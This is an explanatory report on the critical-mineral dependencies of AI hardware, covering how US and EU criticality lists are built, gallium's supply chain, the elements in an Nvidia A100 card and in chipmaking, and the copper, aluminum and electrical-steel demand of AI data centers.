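# Critical mineral dependencies of AI hardware and the risk of resource conflict

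## What makes a mineral critical

A mineral is critical if it is very important to an economy or its security and its supply is at high risk of disruption. In this sense, "mineral" includes metals, gases and even coal. AI hardware, meaning the chips, memory, servers, networking, cooling and power equipment used to train and run AI models, depends on many critical minerals. Some are mined or refined in only one or two countries, whose governments can therefore influence who gets them.

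Gallium is a good example. Manufacturers combine this metal with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors that handle high speeds and heavy electrical loads better than silicon does. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's annual note on the metal, put world output in 2025 at about 900,000 kilograms, a few dozen truckloads. China produced 99 percent of it. At the $580 per kilogram that American importers paid on average, world output would sell for about $520 million. It would sell for far less at Chinese prices. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in 2026 that gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

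American industry used about 19,000 kilograms of gallium metal in 2025, worth about $11 million at the import price. That is a trivial sum for chipmakers, who could pay several times as much without much difficulty. American buyers also spend about $120 million a year on imported gallium-containing wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips. *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a yearlong halt in Chinese supply would reduce US gross domestic product (GDP) by about $1.4 billion, roughly ten times the combined cost of the metal and wafers. About $1.2 billion of that is lost output in industries that use gallium, and only $116 million comes from the higher price they would pay for the gallium they could still get.

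### Importance and supply risk

A mineral must meet both parts of the definition to be critical. Iron ore is as important as any mineral, but the US government does not list it because the country has plenty. A foreign cutoff of gold would hurt the electronics makers that use it, but Nassar and colleagues found that US GDP would rise slightly overall because American mines would get higher prices.

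The US Energy Act of 2020 sets two conditions for a critical mineral. The mineral must be essential to economic or national security and serve a function in manufacturing whose loss would have "significant consequences". Its supply chain must also be vulnerable to disruption from causes such as foreign political risk, military conflict, protectionism or abrupt growth in demand. The European Union similarly requires "high economic importance" and "exposure to high supply risk".

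The US Geological Survey (USGS), the scientific agency of the Interior Department, assesses which minerals are critical and has changed its method with each list. In 2018 it considered how few countries produced a mineral and how much of it the United States imported, and judged the importance of its uses without a numerical measure. In 2022 it quantified importance and also considered how willing and able each producing country was to keep supplying American buyers. For the 2025 list, Nassar and colleagues replaced these indicators with a single measure in dollars.

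They built more than 1,200 scenarios covering 84 mineral commodities. In each one, a single country stops supplying the United States with a single commodity for a year. They worked out how far other producers could fill the gap and at what price, traced the shortage through 402 industries, and arrived at a fall in GDP. Then they multiplied each fall by the probability of that cutoff and added up the results for each mineral:

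expected loss = Σ (probability of the cutoff × fall in GDP if it happens)

Rhodium, which carmakers use in catalytic converters, would cost the United States an estimated $64 billion if South Africa withheld it. The modelers gave that a probability of 3.9 percent, so the expected loss is about $2.5 billion. A Chinese gallium cutoff would cost an estimated $1.4 billion, and the expected loss is the same amount because the modelers assigned a probability of 100 percent to restrictions that China had already announced.

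That choice soon became outdated. As Schnebele notes, Beijing agreed in November 2025 to suspend for a year its ban on selling gallium to American buyers. This barely affects gallium's place on the list, though. If the probability of a gallium cutoff were 40 percent, as the modelers estimated for Chinese cutoffs of several rare earths (a family of chemically similar metals), the expected loss would still be about $570 million, far above the $2 million threshold for inclusion.

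A more serious limitation is that the model cuts off only one country's supply at a time. Russia and South Africa are the main sources of palladium, and in the model each makes up for lost supply from the other, so losing either one costs about $1 billion. Losing both would cost far more, but Nassar and colleagues did not model that case.

The $2 million threshold is a judgment. The modelers sorted the minerals into five risk classes at natural gaps in the data and recommended the top three. Lead and rhenium, which narrowly missed the 2022 list, were included this time, with expected losses of $7 million and $12 million. Nassar and colleagues point out that policymakers could choose a stricter cutoff, such as $100 million, which would leave only about 20 commodities. A mineral below the threshold, such as zirconium, still qualifies if it has only one domestic producer, because a single plant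 closure would then break the supply chain.

### The official lists

The model's results went into a draft list of 54 minerals. The USGS's *Final 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025) has six more, added after agency requests and public comment. The modelers had recommended dropping arsenic and tellurium, but the Department of War wanted them for national security, and both stayed. The Department of Energy asked for uranium and the metallurgical coal used to make steel, and the Department of Agriculture asked for phosphate. The law lets the Secretary of the Interior add a mineral that another agency considers strategic for defense or national security, even if it doesn't meet the criteria. Boron was added after public comment, on the argument that China controls the boron alloy used in steel about as tightly as it controls three similar alloys that had passed the test.

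The U.S. Government Accountability Office observed in *Critical Minerals* (2026) that the list had nearly doubled from 35 entries in 2018. Much of the increase comes from a change in counting, because the 2018 list grouped the rare earths into one entry and the platinum-group metals into another, while the 2025 list names each metal separately. Counted the old way, the 2025 list has 42 entries, a modest increase that includes copper, silicon and silver.

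The Department of Energy keeps its own list of critical *materials*. Under the legal test, set out in the department's *What Are Critical Minerals and Materials?*, a material must have a high risk of supply disruption and serve an essential function in at least one energy technology. By law, every mineral on Interior's list also counts as a critical material. The department's own list has 20 entries, including engineered products that a list of elements would miss. One is electrical steel, which is used in transformer cores. It is mostly iron, which is unlikely ever to look critical, but its supply is at risk because few mills can make it.

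The EU also has two lists. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2024 law, there are 34 critical raw materials and 17 strategic ones, the latter chosen for their role in the green and digital transitions, defense and space. The EU groups metals much as the United States did in 2018, so comparing its 34 entries with the 60 on the American list exaggerates the difference. Indium and tin are still on the American list but not in the European Union's *Critical raw materials* (2024), which includes feldspar, an ingredient of glass and ceramics that the American list omits.

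| Material | Interior Department list | Energy Department's own list | EU list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copper | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, since 2023 | Yes |
| Helium | No (listed in 2018) | Yes, since October 2026 | Yes |
| Silicon carbide | No | Yes, since 2023 | No |
| Potash | Yes | No | No |

Helium's classification has been the most erratic. Chipmakers need it, and the United States is the world's largest producer. According to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026), the USGS listed helium in 2018 and then dropped it because domestic supply seemed secure. The Department of Energy left it off its own list in 2023. *Energy department finalizes critical materials list*, a trade-law summary of that decision, explains that the department considered only materials that end up in the finished product, and helium is used in chip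 factories without becoming part of the chip. The department added helium in October 2026, after war in the Persian Gulf had cut off exports from Qatar.

The gas's properties stayed the same, but different assessors cared about different uses and expected supplies to come from different places. A mineral's place on a list is therefore weak evidence that AI hardware depends on it. Potash, for example, qualifies because American farmers need fertilizer, but losing it would not affect data centers.

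### From deposit to component

"Supply" in these definitions refers to a chain of separate industries, and a shortage can begin in any of them. Gallium's chain starts with bauxite, the ore of aluminum, which contains an average of about 50 grams of gallium per ton. At gallium's price, that is too little to justify mining bauxite for gallium alone, so miners dig it for the aluminum. Refineries then dissolve the bauxite in hot caustic soda to extract alumina, or aluminum oxide. Some of the gallium dissolves too and builds up in the liquid as the refinery reuses it. A refinery with the right equipment can recover the gallium as low-purity metal, which is roughly 99.99 percent gallium.

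That is still far too impure for a chip, so a second group of firms purifies the metal until impurities are down to about one part per million or less. Other firms combine it with arsenic, grow the compound into a crystal and slice the crystal into wafers, or deposit gallium nitride as a thin film on a wafer of another material. Chipmakers then build power converters, radio amplifiers and the lasers that send data through optical fiber.

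A country can be strong at one stage of production and absent from another. The United States has not produced primary gallium, meaning metal newly extracted from ore, since 1987, but a company in New York purifies imported metal and factory scrap to high grade. Limited expertise also restricts supply. According to the IEA, only one or two specialized firms supply the equipment for refining ultra-high-purity gallium.

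The stages also make trade figures misleading. Between 2021 and 2024 the United States bought 28 percent of its gallium metal from Canada, 22 percent from Japan and 18 percent from China. But Canada has no primary production and Japan makes about 3,000 kilograms a year, so much of what they sell must have started as Chinese metal or scrap. Nassar and colleagues corrected for this by attributing imports from non-producing countries to the countries that make the material.

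Geologists distinguish a mineral's resources from its reserves. Resources include everything that people could extract now or might reasonably extract one day, while reserves are the part they can extract profitably at current prices with current technology. Most American bauxite is a resource but not a reserve, because it contains too much silica for making alumina cheaply. Since reserves depend on price and technology, they can grow without anyone finding new ore, and a low reserve figure does not mean that the world is about to run out.

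Gallium is also a by-product metal. Producers recover it while making another material, so its output depends on plants built for that material. The USGS counts 35 of the 60 minerals on the American list as at least partly by-products or co-products. Indium comes from zinc production, tellurium mostly from copper, and cobalt from copper and nickel. Hafnium is a by-product of zirconium, which is a by-product of titanium and tin.

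When copper becomes expensive, companies explore for it and open new mines, but a higher price has less effect on the supply of a by-product. If gallium doubles in price, nobody opens a bauxite mine, because gallium is a negligible part of what the mine earns. At most, alumina refineries install equipment to recover gallium they now throw away. This can add a good deal of supply while much of the gallium is wasted, but very little once refineries are recovering most of it. By-product supply can also fall when demand for the by-product is high, because a zinc smelter that closes when zinc is unprofitable stops producing indium too.

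### Scarcity, dependence, concentration and vulnerability

A mineral is scarce, strictly speaking, when there is little of it in the ground, though people often use the word to mean something else. Tellurium is among the rarest elements in the earth's crust, yet Nassar and colleagues estimate that losing Chinese tellurium would cost roughly nothing, because a copper operation in Utah now recovers it and the United States has become a net exporter.

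Dependence means that a user cannot easily do without the material. American fertilizer makers, for example, need potash and get about 90 percent of their net imports from Canada. Concentration means that few countries or companies supply the material, and analysts often measure this with an index based on market shares. China refines nearly all the world's ytterbium, but this rare earth has few uses, and a cutoff would cost the United States only about $7 million. Vulnerability means that losing the supply would do serious harm, as with South African rhodium, whose loss would cost an estimated $64 billion.

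Gallium is critical even though it is abundant. Its users depend on it, China makes nearly all of it, and the harm from losing it would be many times its price. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tons of gallium, equal to over a thousand years of production at the 2025 rate, though companies could never recover all of it. More refineries outside China would therefore reduce the supply risk far more than new deposits would.

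Vulnerability gives a supplier an opportunity, but it doesn't determine what governments or armed groups do with such opportunities. Economic coercion is a state's use or threat of economic loss to change another state's behavior, for instance by withholding a metal until a rival lifts its tariffs. A resource war is a war between states in which gaining or keeping a natural resource is a main aim. Civil conflict is organized armed violence within a state, between its government and armed groups or among such groups. Mining revenue may fund the fighting even if the mine didn't cause it.

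## Which materials chips and chipmaking need

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Data center operators usually buy accelerators as cards or modules. Each has a large silicon chip and its memory in one package, which sits on a circuit board next to the regulators that supply the chip and memory with current. A metal block on top draws off the heat.

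Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, found 32 elements in an Nvidia A100, the most widely used accelerator for AI training from 2020 to late 2023. They took the card apart, ground up the pieces, burned off the plastic, dissolved the residue in acid and analyzed the solution. Copper made up 1,374 grams of the card's roughly 1.5 kilograms, and about 95 percent of that copper was in the heat sink. The package with the processor and memory contained 3.7 grams of silicon.

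Helium and neon are missing from the list because neither stays in the product. Gallium, germanium, indium, tantalum and tungsten are also missing. One of the acid treatments was meant to extract gallium and tantalum, so the card probably contained little or no gallium or tantalum.

Chipmaking uses embedded materials, which stay in the finished product, and consumed materials, which leave the factory as exhaust, wastewater or scrap. Dissecting a chip will not reveal the consumed materials. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025), which studied the A100 card, cautions that the elements in the card are only a subset of those used to make it. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the semiconductor industry needs more than 85 percent of all nonradioactive elements, roughly twice as many as were found in the A100.

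### From quartz to wafer

Silicon starts as quartz, one of the most common minerals on earth. The world extracted about 4.1 million tons of quartz in 2019, and 41,000 tons, or 1 percent, went to the electronics industry. That 1 percent differs from the rest in its purity, which Roussilhe and colleagues traced through three stages.

Smelters first heat quartz with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon metal that is 98 to 99 percent pure. Refiners then convert the metal into a gas, purify the gas, and deposit silicon from it onto hot rods. The resulting polysilicon has about one unwanted atom per billion and consists of many small crystals. A chip needs a single crystal, so crystal growers use the Czochralski process, in which they melt the polysilicon, touch a small seed crystal to the surface, and slowly pull it upward while turning it. Silicon freezes onto the seed and continues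 its pattern, forming an ingot as tall as a person. Apart from some dissolved oxygen, the ingot has no more than one unwanted atom per 100 billion. Saws then cut it into wafers.

Crystal growers hold the molten silicon in a crucible of high-purity fused quartz. Silicon melts at about 1,414°C and, once molten, reacts with almost anything it touches, including the crucible. Quartz consists of silicon and oxygen, so the only thing it adds in quantity is oxygen, which wafer makers can tolerate. Any metals in the quartz would also enter the melt, so crucible makers need quartz with extremely few of them, and few deposits are pure enough. The crucible softens in the heat and cracks as it cools, so growers throw it away after one crystal or a handful. Wafers for processors and memory therefore depend on high-purity quartz, even though the finished chips contain none. Some power devices and detectors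 use silicon grown without a crucible.

Purity matters because chipmakers control silicon's conductivity by deliberately adding a few foreign atoms, which is called doping. Boron leaves the crystal short of electrons, while phosphorus and arsenic give it extra ones. Some impurities have a similar effect where it isn't wanted, and stray metals make transistors leak current. The problem gets worse as transistors shrink. Industry guidelines for features smaller than 90 nanometers call for chemicals so pure that laboratories must be able to detect impurities below one part per trillion.

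Few firms can meet such standards. Roussilhe and colleagues counted only 35 factories worldwide that can make single-crystal wafers, and even fewer that make the 300-millimeter ones used for advanced chips.

### Gases and chemicals that leave no trace

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits by repeating a cycle. It lays down a thin film, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, projects a pattern onto the resist, etches away the film the pattern leaves bare, and cleans the wafer. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) puts the total for chipmaking as a whole at more than 1,000 steps and about 500 chemicals. Most of those chemicals do not stay on the wafer.

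Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use neon to help produce their light. The light comes from a gas laser, in which an electric discharge joins argon and fluorine atoms into short-lived molecules that give off ultraviolet light as they break apart. Neon makes up 90 to 98 percent of the gas mixture, according to Roussilhe and colleagues, because it is inert and passes energy to the other atoms when it collides with them. The fluorine gradually corrodes the inside of the laser and contaminates the mixture, so operators have to keep replacing the gas.

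The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and hydrogen instead of neon. Chipmakers still need neon because they use EUV only for the finest layers and print the rest with DUV. Like gallium, neon is a by-product. Air everywhere contains it, but separating it is profitable only at plants that produce at least 800 tons of oxygen a day, and the largest of those serve steelworks. In 2017, 40 plants could extract a crude mix of neon and helium, and only 18 could purify the neon.

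Chipmakers use fluorine for most etching. A gas such as carbon tetrafluoride flows into a vacuum chamber, where an electric field breaks it apart. The freed fluorine combines with silicon on the wafer to form silicon tetrafluoride, another gas, which pumps remove. Few elements can turn a solid film into gas so cleanly. Fluorine also helps deposit tungsten. Tungsten hexafluoride carries the metal to the wafer as a gas, then breaks down on the hot surface and leaves the tungsten behind. Liquid hydrofluoric acid strips off silicon dioxide while removing very little of the silicon beneath.

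This fluorine usually comes from fluorspar, a mineral also used to make steel and aluminum (*Contested Temporalities in Critical Minerals and Resource Extraction for Electric Vehicles*, 2026). Much of the gas escapes after use. Schön and colleagues report that fluorinated gases account for as much as 80 to 90 percent of fabs' direct greenhouse gas emissions.

Chipmakers use helium mainly to carry heat. Plasma warms a wafer during etching, and the vacuum chamber has no air to cool it, so manufacturers feed helium into the thin gap between the wafer and its chilled holder. This keeps the wafer's temperature even, which keeps the etching even. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as air and doesn't react with the wafer. Fabs also use it to carry reactive vapors and to find leaks, because its atoms pass through gaps that stop larger ones. Fabs without recovery equipment release the helium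 with their exhaust. The Energy Department didn't take these uses into account in its 2023 list.

Fabs also use up some rare earths. Toolmakers coat etching chambers with yttrium oxide, which fluorine attacks only slowly, and some slurries that polish wafers flat contain cerium oxide.

Chipmakers keep their recipes secret, so the amount of helium, neon or fluorine used to make one accelerator is not public. Roussilhe and colleagues had to piece together a list of elements and purities from suppliers' catalogs, patents and the little that TSMC and Intel have published. Any figure for grams of critical minerals per AI chip therefore covers, at most, the materials that remain in the chip.

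Even materials that become part of the chip are partly lost during manufacturing. Many metals reach the wafer by sputtering, in which charged atoms strike a slab of pure metal and knock material loose. Some of the metal lands on the wafer, and the rest coats the chamber or stays in the worn-out slab. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cites an Energy Department estimate that manufacturers can lose more than half of the raw material while making a semiconductor.

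### Metals in the transistors and wiring

A transistor is a switch in which voltage on a gate lets current flow through a silicon channel underneath. A film of hafnium oxide about two nanometers thick keeps current from leaking between the gate and the channel. Many processors also contain a trace of germanium, in a silicon-germanium alloy at the ends of some channels. The alloy's atoms sit slightly farther apart than silicon's, which squeezes the channel and lets current move faster.

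Tungsten fills the tiny holes that connect transistors to the wiring above. It withstands the heat of later manufacturing steps and doesn't spread into the silicon. Chipmakers deposit it from a gas, so it can fill a deep, narrow hole without leaving a void.

Chipmakers use copper for most of a chip's wiring because silver is the only metal that conducts better. But copper atoms drift into the surrounding insulation and ruin any transistors they reach. Before filling a trench with copper, chipmakers therefore line it with a few nanometers of tantalum and tantalum nitride, which copper can hardly penetrate. They often add a layer of cobalt next to help the copper stick, and some have used cobalt for the shortest wires. *From Mine to Microchip*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, names copper and cobalt as the metals used for a chip's wiring.

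As wires get thinner, the lining takes up more of the trench and electrons hit the walls more often, so resistance rises. This is one reason chipmakers keep adding to the list of metals they use. Chips had three or four layers of copper wiring in the early 2000s, while recent Nvidia and Apple chips have more than 20 layers of metal.

Chips contain very little of these metals by weight. The A100's processor and memory together contain 1 milligram of cobalt and 81 milligrams of copper, about 1/17,000 of the copper on the card. A solid sheet of tungsten 0.1 micrometers thick, covering a chip the size of the A100's, would weigh under 2 milligrams, and the actual contacts fill only part of that area.

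### The package and the board

Packaging, which used to mean little more than putting a chip in a protective case, is a large part of an AI accelerator's design because the processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. Makers stack memory chips to form high-bandwidth memory and place the stacks next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring. Copper runs vertically through the stacked chips in channels called through-silicon vias.

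Reinbigler and Martin, in *Toward a Metal Usage Effectiveness metric in Data Centers*, worked out how to estimate the metal in such parts from their dimensions, since manufacturers do not disclose it. For a via of diameter *d* and height *h*, the sum is simple:

volume of copper = π × (*d* / 2)² × *h*

A via 5 micrometers wide and 50 micrometers tall holds about 9 billionths of a gram of copper, so a million of them hold about 9 milligrams.

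Tin joins the layers of the package and fastens the package to the board. It melts at 232°C, low enough to solder electronics without damaging them, and adding bismuth lowers the melting point further. The A100 contains 20 grams of tin and almost 3 grams of bismuth. A nickel-plated copper lid often covers the package and spreads the heat.

Gold and palladium protect connections because they resist corrosion, and even a thin layer of oxide can block a small contact. The A100 contains about 43 milligrams of gold and 200 milligrams of palladium, three-quarters of it on the circuit board. *More than Carbon* also reports that the gold is mainly in connections on the board and inside smaller chip packages, not in the main processor. A million A100s would contain about 43 kilograms of gold, while the whole electronics industry used 271 tons in 2023.

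The board also carries capacitors, which store charge and release it when the processor suddenly draws more current. The regulators on an A100 may have to supply 600 to 1,000 amperes at peak, several times what a typical house can draw. Tantalum suits these capacitors because manufacturers can press its powder into a sponge-like pellet with a very large internal surface and grow a very thin insulating oxide over it, which lets a small part store a lot of charge.

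The A100's capacitors seem to be mostly ceramic rather than tantalum. Its board contains 3.47 grams of barium and 1.21 grams of titanium, or one atom of barium for each atom of titanium, which is the ratio in barium titanate, the insulator in ceramic capacitors. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists tantalum among the metals on accelerator boards, and it may be right about some of them. Board designers can often choose between the two types of capacitor, so tantalum matters more to the chip's wiring, where the amounts are much smaller but there is no ready alternative.

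### Grams per card and per server

Schön and colleagues cite estimates for a standard rack server, which weighs about 15.8 kilograms and is mostly steel. The figures below compare that server with the single A100 card that Falk and colleagues analyzed.

| Material | One A100 card (grams) | One standard server (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,374 | 1,000 |
| Aluminum | 6.9 | 1,420 |
| Tin | 20 | 60 |
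| Silicon | 13 | No figure |
| Tungsten | None reported | 10 |
| Gold | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| Palladium | 0.2 | No figure |
| Tantalum | None reported | 0.3 |
| Rare earths | None reported | 0.7–5 |

One A100 card contains more copper than a standard server. AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators, and eight A100s would contain about 11 kilograms of copper, not counting the rest of the server. The rare earths in a standard server are in the magnets of its hard disk drives, so a server without such drives needs far less of them. The tungsten figure is somewhat doubtful because the estimate assigns all 10 grams to chip wiring, and it would take thousands of large processors to hold that much in their contacts.

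There is no public list of materials for AI servers equivalent to the one for the standard server. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a carbon footprint document for a newer eight-GPU board, reports that the company collected material composition data for components making up more than 90 percent of the product's weight. But outside researchers still rely heavily on the A100, which came out in 2020.

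*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates resource depletion for 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013, weighting the quantity of each metal by its rarity. Estimated depletion per card stayed mostly flat over the period. That result was almost inevitable, because the paper models every card with the same heat sink, board and casing, based on the A100's, and those parts account for nearly all of the total. By the paper's figures, the A100's processor and memory contribute about 0.1 percent.

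Depletion also differs from supply risk. A measure based on rarity and weight will highlight the copper heat sink on top of the card. A shortage of copper heat sinks would be expensive, but manufacturers can use aluminum if they accept worse cooling, whereas a fab that runs out of etching gas has to stop. Market value is similarly misleading. Roussilhe and colleagues cite UN data showing that gallium, germanium, indium, the rare earths, selenium, tantalum and tellurium together made up 0.77 percent of the value of everything mined in 2018, excluding coal.

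### Where gallium, indium and germanium come in

AI processors and their memory are made of silicon, though people often say the processors are made of gallium. FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025), for example, describes the GPUs that train AI models as "containing gallium arsenide semiconductors". But Falk and colleagues reported no gallium anywhere on the A100. They did find 34 milligrams of arsenic, but 80 percent of it was in the heat sink, which contains no chips. That arsenic was probably an impurity in the copper.

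Electrons move several times faster through gallium arsenide than through silicon, and engineers once hoped to build computers with it, but silicon proved more practical. It forms a stable insulating oxide, its wafers are bigger and cheaper, and it is better suited to the paired transistors that keep a processor's power use down. CSIS lists gallium among the dopants that chipmakers add to silicon, but they normally use boron instead, and the amounts of gallium would be minute.

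AI hardware uses gallium in the equipment around the processor, starting with the power supply. Electricity enters a data center at high voltage and must come down to about one volt at the chip. Power converters lower the voltage in stages by switching current on and off, often hundreds of thousands of times a second, and each switch wastes a little energy as heat. Gallium nitride wastes less than silicon because it has a wider bandgap, which is the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current. The bandgap is 3.4 electron volts in gallium nitride, according to GAO, and about 1.1 in silicon. A material with a wide bandgap can block a given voltage with a much thinner layer, which has less resistance and switches faster.

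Gallium nitride transistors need little gallium. A gallium nitride film 5 micrometers thick on a 200-millimeter silicon wafer contains about 0.8 grams of gallium, enough for thousands of transistors. Silicon carbide, with a bandgap of 3.2 electron volts, is a mature alternative that handles higher voltages but switches less efficiently. The A100's own regulators showed no gallium, so the last step down to the chip's voltage appears to use silicon, at least on that card.

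AI hardware also uses gallium in its optical data links. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, and electrical signals fade quickly in copper cable. According to Reinbigler and Martin, the American supercomputer Frontier uses copper cables shorter than 1.5 meters to link its computing nodes to nearby switches. Copper also connects the switches within a group, while optical fiber connects the groups. At each end of a fiber, a transceiver converts electrical signals to light and back, which requires a laser.

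Silicon makes a very poor laser because when an electron in it drops to a lower energy, the energy nearly always ends up as heat. In gallium arsenide and indium phosphide, much of that energy comes out as light. Gallium arsenide lasers typically emit at about 850 nanometers, which suits optical links of up to roughly 100 meters. Indium phosphide lasers emit at around 1,310 or 1,550 nanometers, where glass absorbs much less light, so they serve longer links. Some manufacturers now guide and modulate the light in silicon, but they still attach an indium phosphide laser to produce it. Both kinds of laser are made from solid wafers of the compound rather than thin films on silicon. A 150-millimeter gallium arsenide wafer contains about 30 grams of gallium.

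Optical fiber contains germanium. Each fiber has a glass core inside a glass cladding, and light stays in the core only if the core bends light more strongly than the cladding does. Adding germanium dioxide makes the core bend light more strongly and leaves the glass clear. Fiber makers account for about a third of germanium demand, according to CSIS. They also need helium to cool the glass as they draw it into a thread. Networking equipment also uses silicon-germanium chips to handle some of its fast signals.

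A gallium cutoff would affect the companies that make power supplies and transceivers, but it would not stop a fab from making AI processors. Power supply makers could go back to silicon and accept more waste heat. Transceiver makers would have a harder time, because replacing gallium arsenide lasers with indium phosphide ones would still require a compound semiconductor, and many indium phosphide lasers also contain some gallium. GAO expects new materials that could replace today's compound semiconductors to be more than ten years away.

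The last column of the table below shows whether manufacturers have a qualified substitute, meaning one they have already approved for production in the same role.

| Material | What it does | Embedded or consumed | Qualified substitute today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Holds molten silicon | Consumed | Partly: synthetic silica can line the crucible |
| Silicon | Forms the processor, memory and interposer | Embedded | No |
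| Neon | Fills DUV lasers | Consumed | Only in layers printed with EUV |
| Fluorine compounds | Etch films, clean wafers, deliver tungsten | Consumed | No, though one fluorine gas can sometimes replace another |
| Helium | Cools wafers, carries vapors, reveals leaks | Consumed | For some carrier uses, not generally for wafer cooling |
| Hafnium | Insulates transistor gates | Embedded | No |
| Tungsten | Connects transistors to wiring | Embedded | In some chips: cobalt |
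| Copper | Wires chips and boards, removes heat | Embedded | Aluminum in heat sinks; little in fine wiring |
| Cobalt | Lines copper wires | Embedded | Varies by manufacturing process |
| Tantalum, in wiring | Keeps copper from spreading | Embedded | No |
| Tantalum, in capacitors | Stores charge | Embedded | Often: ceramic capacitors |
| Tin | Solders parts together | Embedded | No |
| Gold and palladium | Protect contacts from corrosion | Embedded | Partly: each can replace the other in some platings |
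| Gallium nitride | Switches current in power supplies | Embedded | Yes, with losses: silicon or silicon carbide |
| Gallium arsenide | Produces light for short links | Embedded | Partly: indium phosphide lasers, or copper cable over a few meters |
| Indium phosphide | Produces light for longer links | Embedded | No |
| Germanium | Keeps light in the core of a fiber | Embedded | Only in special fibers with a pure silica core |

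## Which materials data centers need, and AI's share of world demand

Most of the metal in an AI data center is in the building and its power supply, not in the chips. Operators measure a site by the power it can draw, and the largest AI projects aim for a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). An A100 card draws up to 400 watts, so 2.5 million of them would use a full gigawatt, leaving nothing for cooling. Those cards would contain about 3,400 metric tons of copper, whereas S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that AI training sites need 39 tons per megawatt, or 39,000 tons for a gigawatt.

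### Copper, aluminum and electrical steel

Electricity reaches a large data center at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts. Transformers lower the voltage, switchgear cuts off faulty circuits, and cables and busbars (solid metal bars) carry the power to the racks. Power is voltage times current, so delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. A rack that uses a megawatt needs about 1,250 amperes at 800 volts, but about 18,500 amperes at the 54 volts common inside today's racks. Conductors must be thicker to carry more current without overheating. Cooling also uses copper, in pipes, heat exchangers and the cold plates that transfer heat from processors to a liquid.

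Backup equipment adds a good deal to a data center's copper use. Operators in China often duplicate all their power equipment, and S&P Global estimates that AI training sites there use 47 tons of copper per megawatt. Cryptocurrency miners need only 21 tons per megawatt because they can tolerate an outage.

Aluminum conducts about 60 percent as well as copper, so an aluminum cable needs a cross-section about two-thirds larger to match a copper one, though it weighs only half as much. Overhead lines are mainly aluminum because weight matters most there, but the cable's extra thickness is a drawback in a crowded server hall, where space matters most. Inside the building, about 55 percent of the aluminum goes into cooling and 25 percent into racks and enclosures, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre metals demand isn't an asset story. It's a grid story* (2026). The consultancy expects this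 use to peak at 0.6 to 0.9 million tons a year, about 1 percent of what the world's smelters now produce.

Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, which is iron with about 3 percent silicon. Few mills can roll and heat it so that its crystals line up in the direction that magnetizes most easily, which reduces the energy lost each time the current reverses. Ansar, Lezak and Wolf report in *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) that buyers now wait two to three years for power transformers that once took weeks to obtain, and pay two to three times the pre-2020 price. Builders can finish a data center in 18 to 24 months, so some completed data centers have stood idle while their owners waited for a substation.

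### Batteries, magnets and solder

Batteries power a data center for the minutes its backup generators need to start. They also smooth out power demand during AI training, when thousands of processors pause and resume together. According to the IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an AI site's load can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

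Many of these batteries are lithium-ion, with graphite in the negative electrode. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* also lists cobalt as a data-center battery metal, but only some types of lithium-ion cell contain it. Lithium iron phosphate cells, which are common in stationary batteries, do not.

Data centers need much less battery material than electric cars do. Backing up a one-gigawatt data center for five minutes takes about 83 megawatt-hours of storage, roughly what 1,400 electric cars carry. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. If those batteries could run for two hours, they would hold as much energy as about 800,000 electric cars. People bought roughly 20 million electric cars in 2025.

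Hard disk drives contain rare-earth magnets. AI servers mostly use flash memory instead, but operators still keep bulk data on disks. Some fans and pumps also have rare-earth magnets, which allow smaller, more efficient motors. Others use cheap ferrite magnets or none at all.

Tin and silver occur in small amounts almost everywhere in a data center. Tin is used in solder and often coats busbars to prevent corrosion. Silver lines the contacts of switches and makes up about 3 percent of a common lead-free solder. At 20 grams per card, the 2.5 million A100s would contain 50 tons of tin, compared with the roughly 300,000 tons mined each year.

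### Why copper estimates differ so widely

The most quoted copper figure comes from a single Microsoft data center in Chicago. *Why AI tools and data centres are driving copper demand* (2025), a page by BHP, one of the largest copper miners, cites a study that found 2,177 tons of copper there. Ansar and colleagues give the site's capacity as 80 MW, so it used about 27 tons per megawatt. But the building dates from 2009, as Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* points out, so the figure is a poor guide to AI servers. The same article collects several competing estimates, and S&P Global (2024) reported a much lower one from the bank Macquarie.

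| Estimate | Copper (tons per MW) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Macquarie | 4.2 | Modern site, with fiber replacing much copper data cable |
| Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware | 10–15 | Conventional site |
| Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware | 25–30 | AI-focused site |
| Microsoft, Chicago | 27 | One site from 2009 |
| S&P Global | 39 | AI training site outside China |
| S&P Global | 47 | AI training site in China |
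| Schneider Electric | 66 | A site over its whole life, including refits |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Schneider's figure includes equipment that operators will replace years later, and S&P Global's includes duplicate power systems that other analysts may leave out. "Megawatt" can also refer to the power used by the servers alone or by the whole site, and cooling can make the second figure a fifth or more larger.

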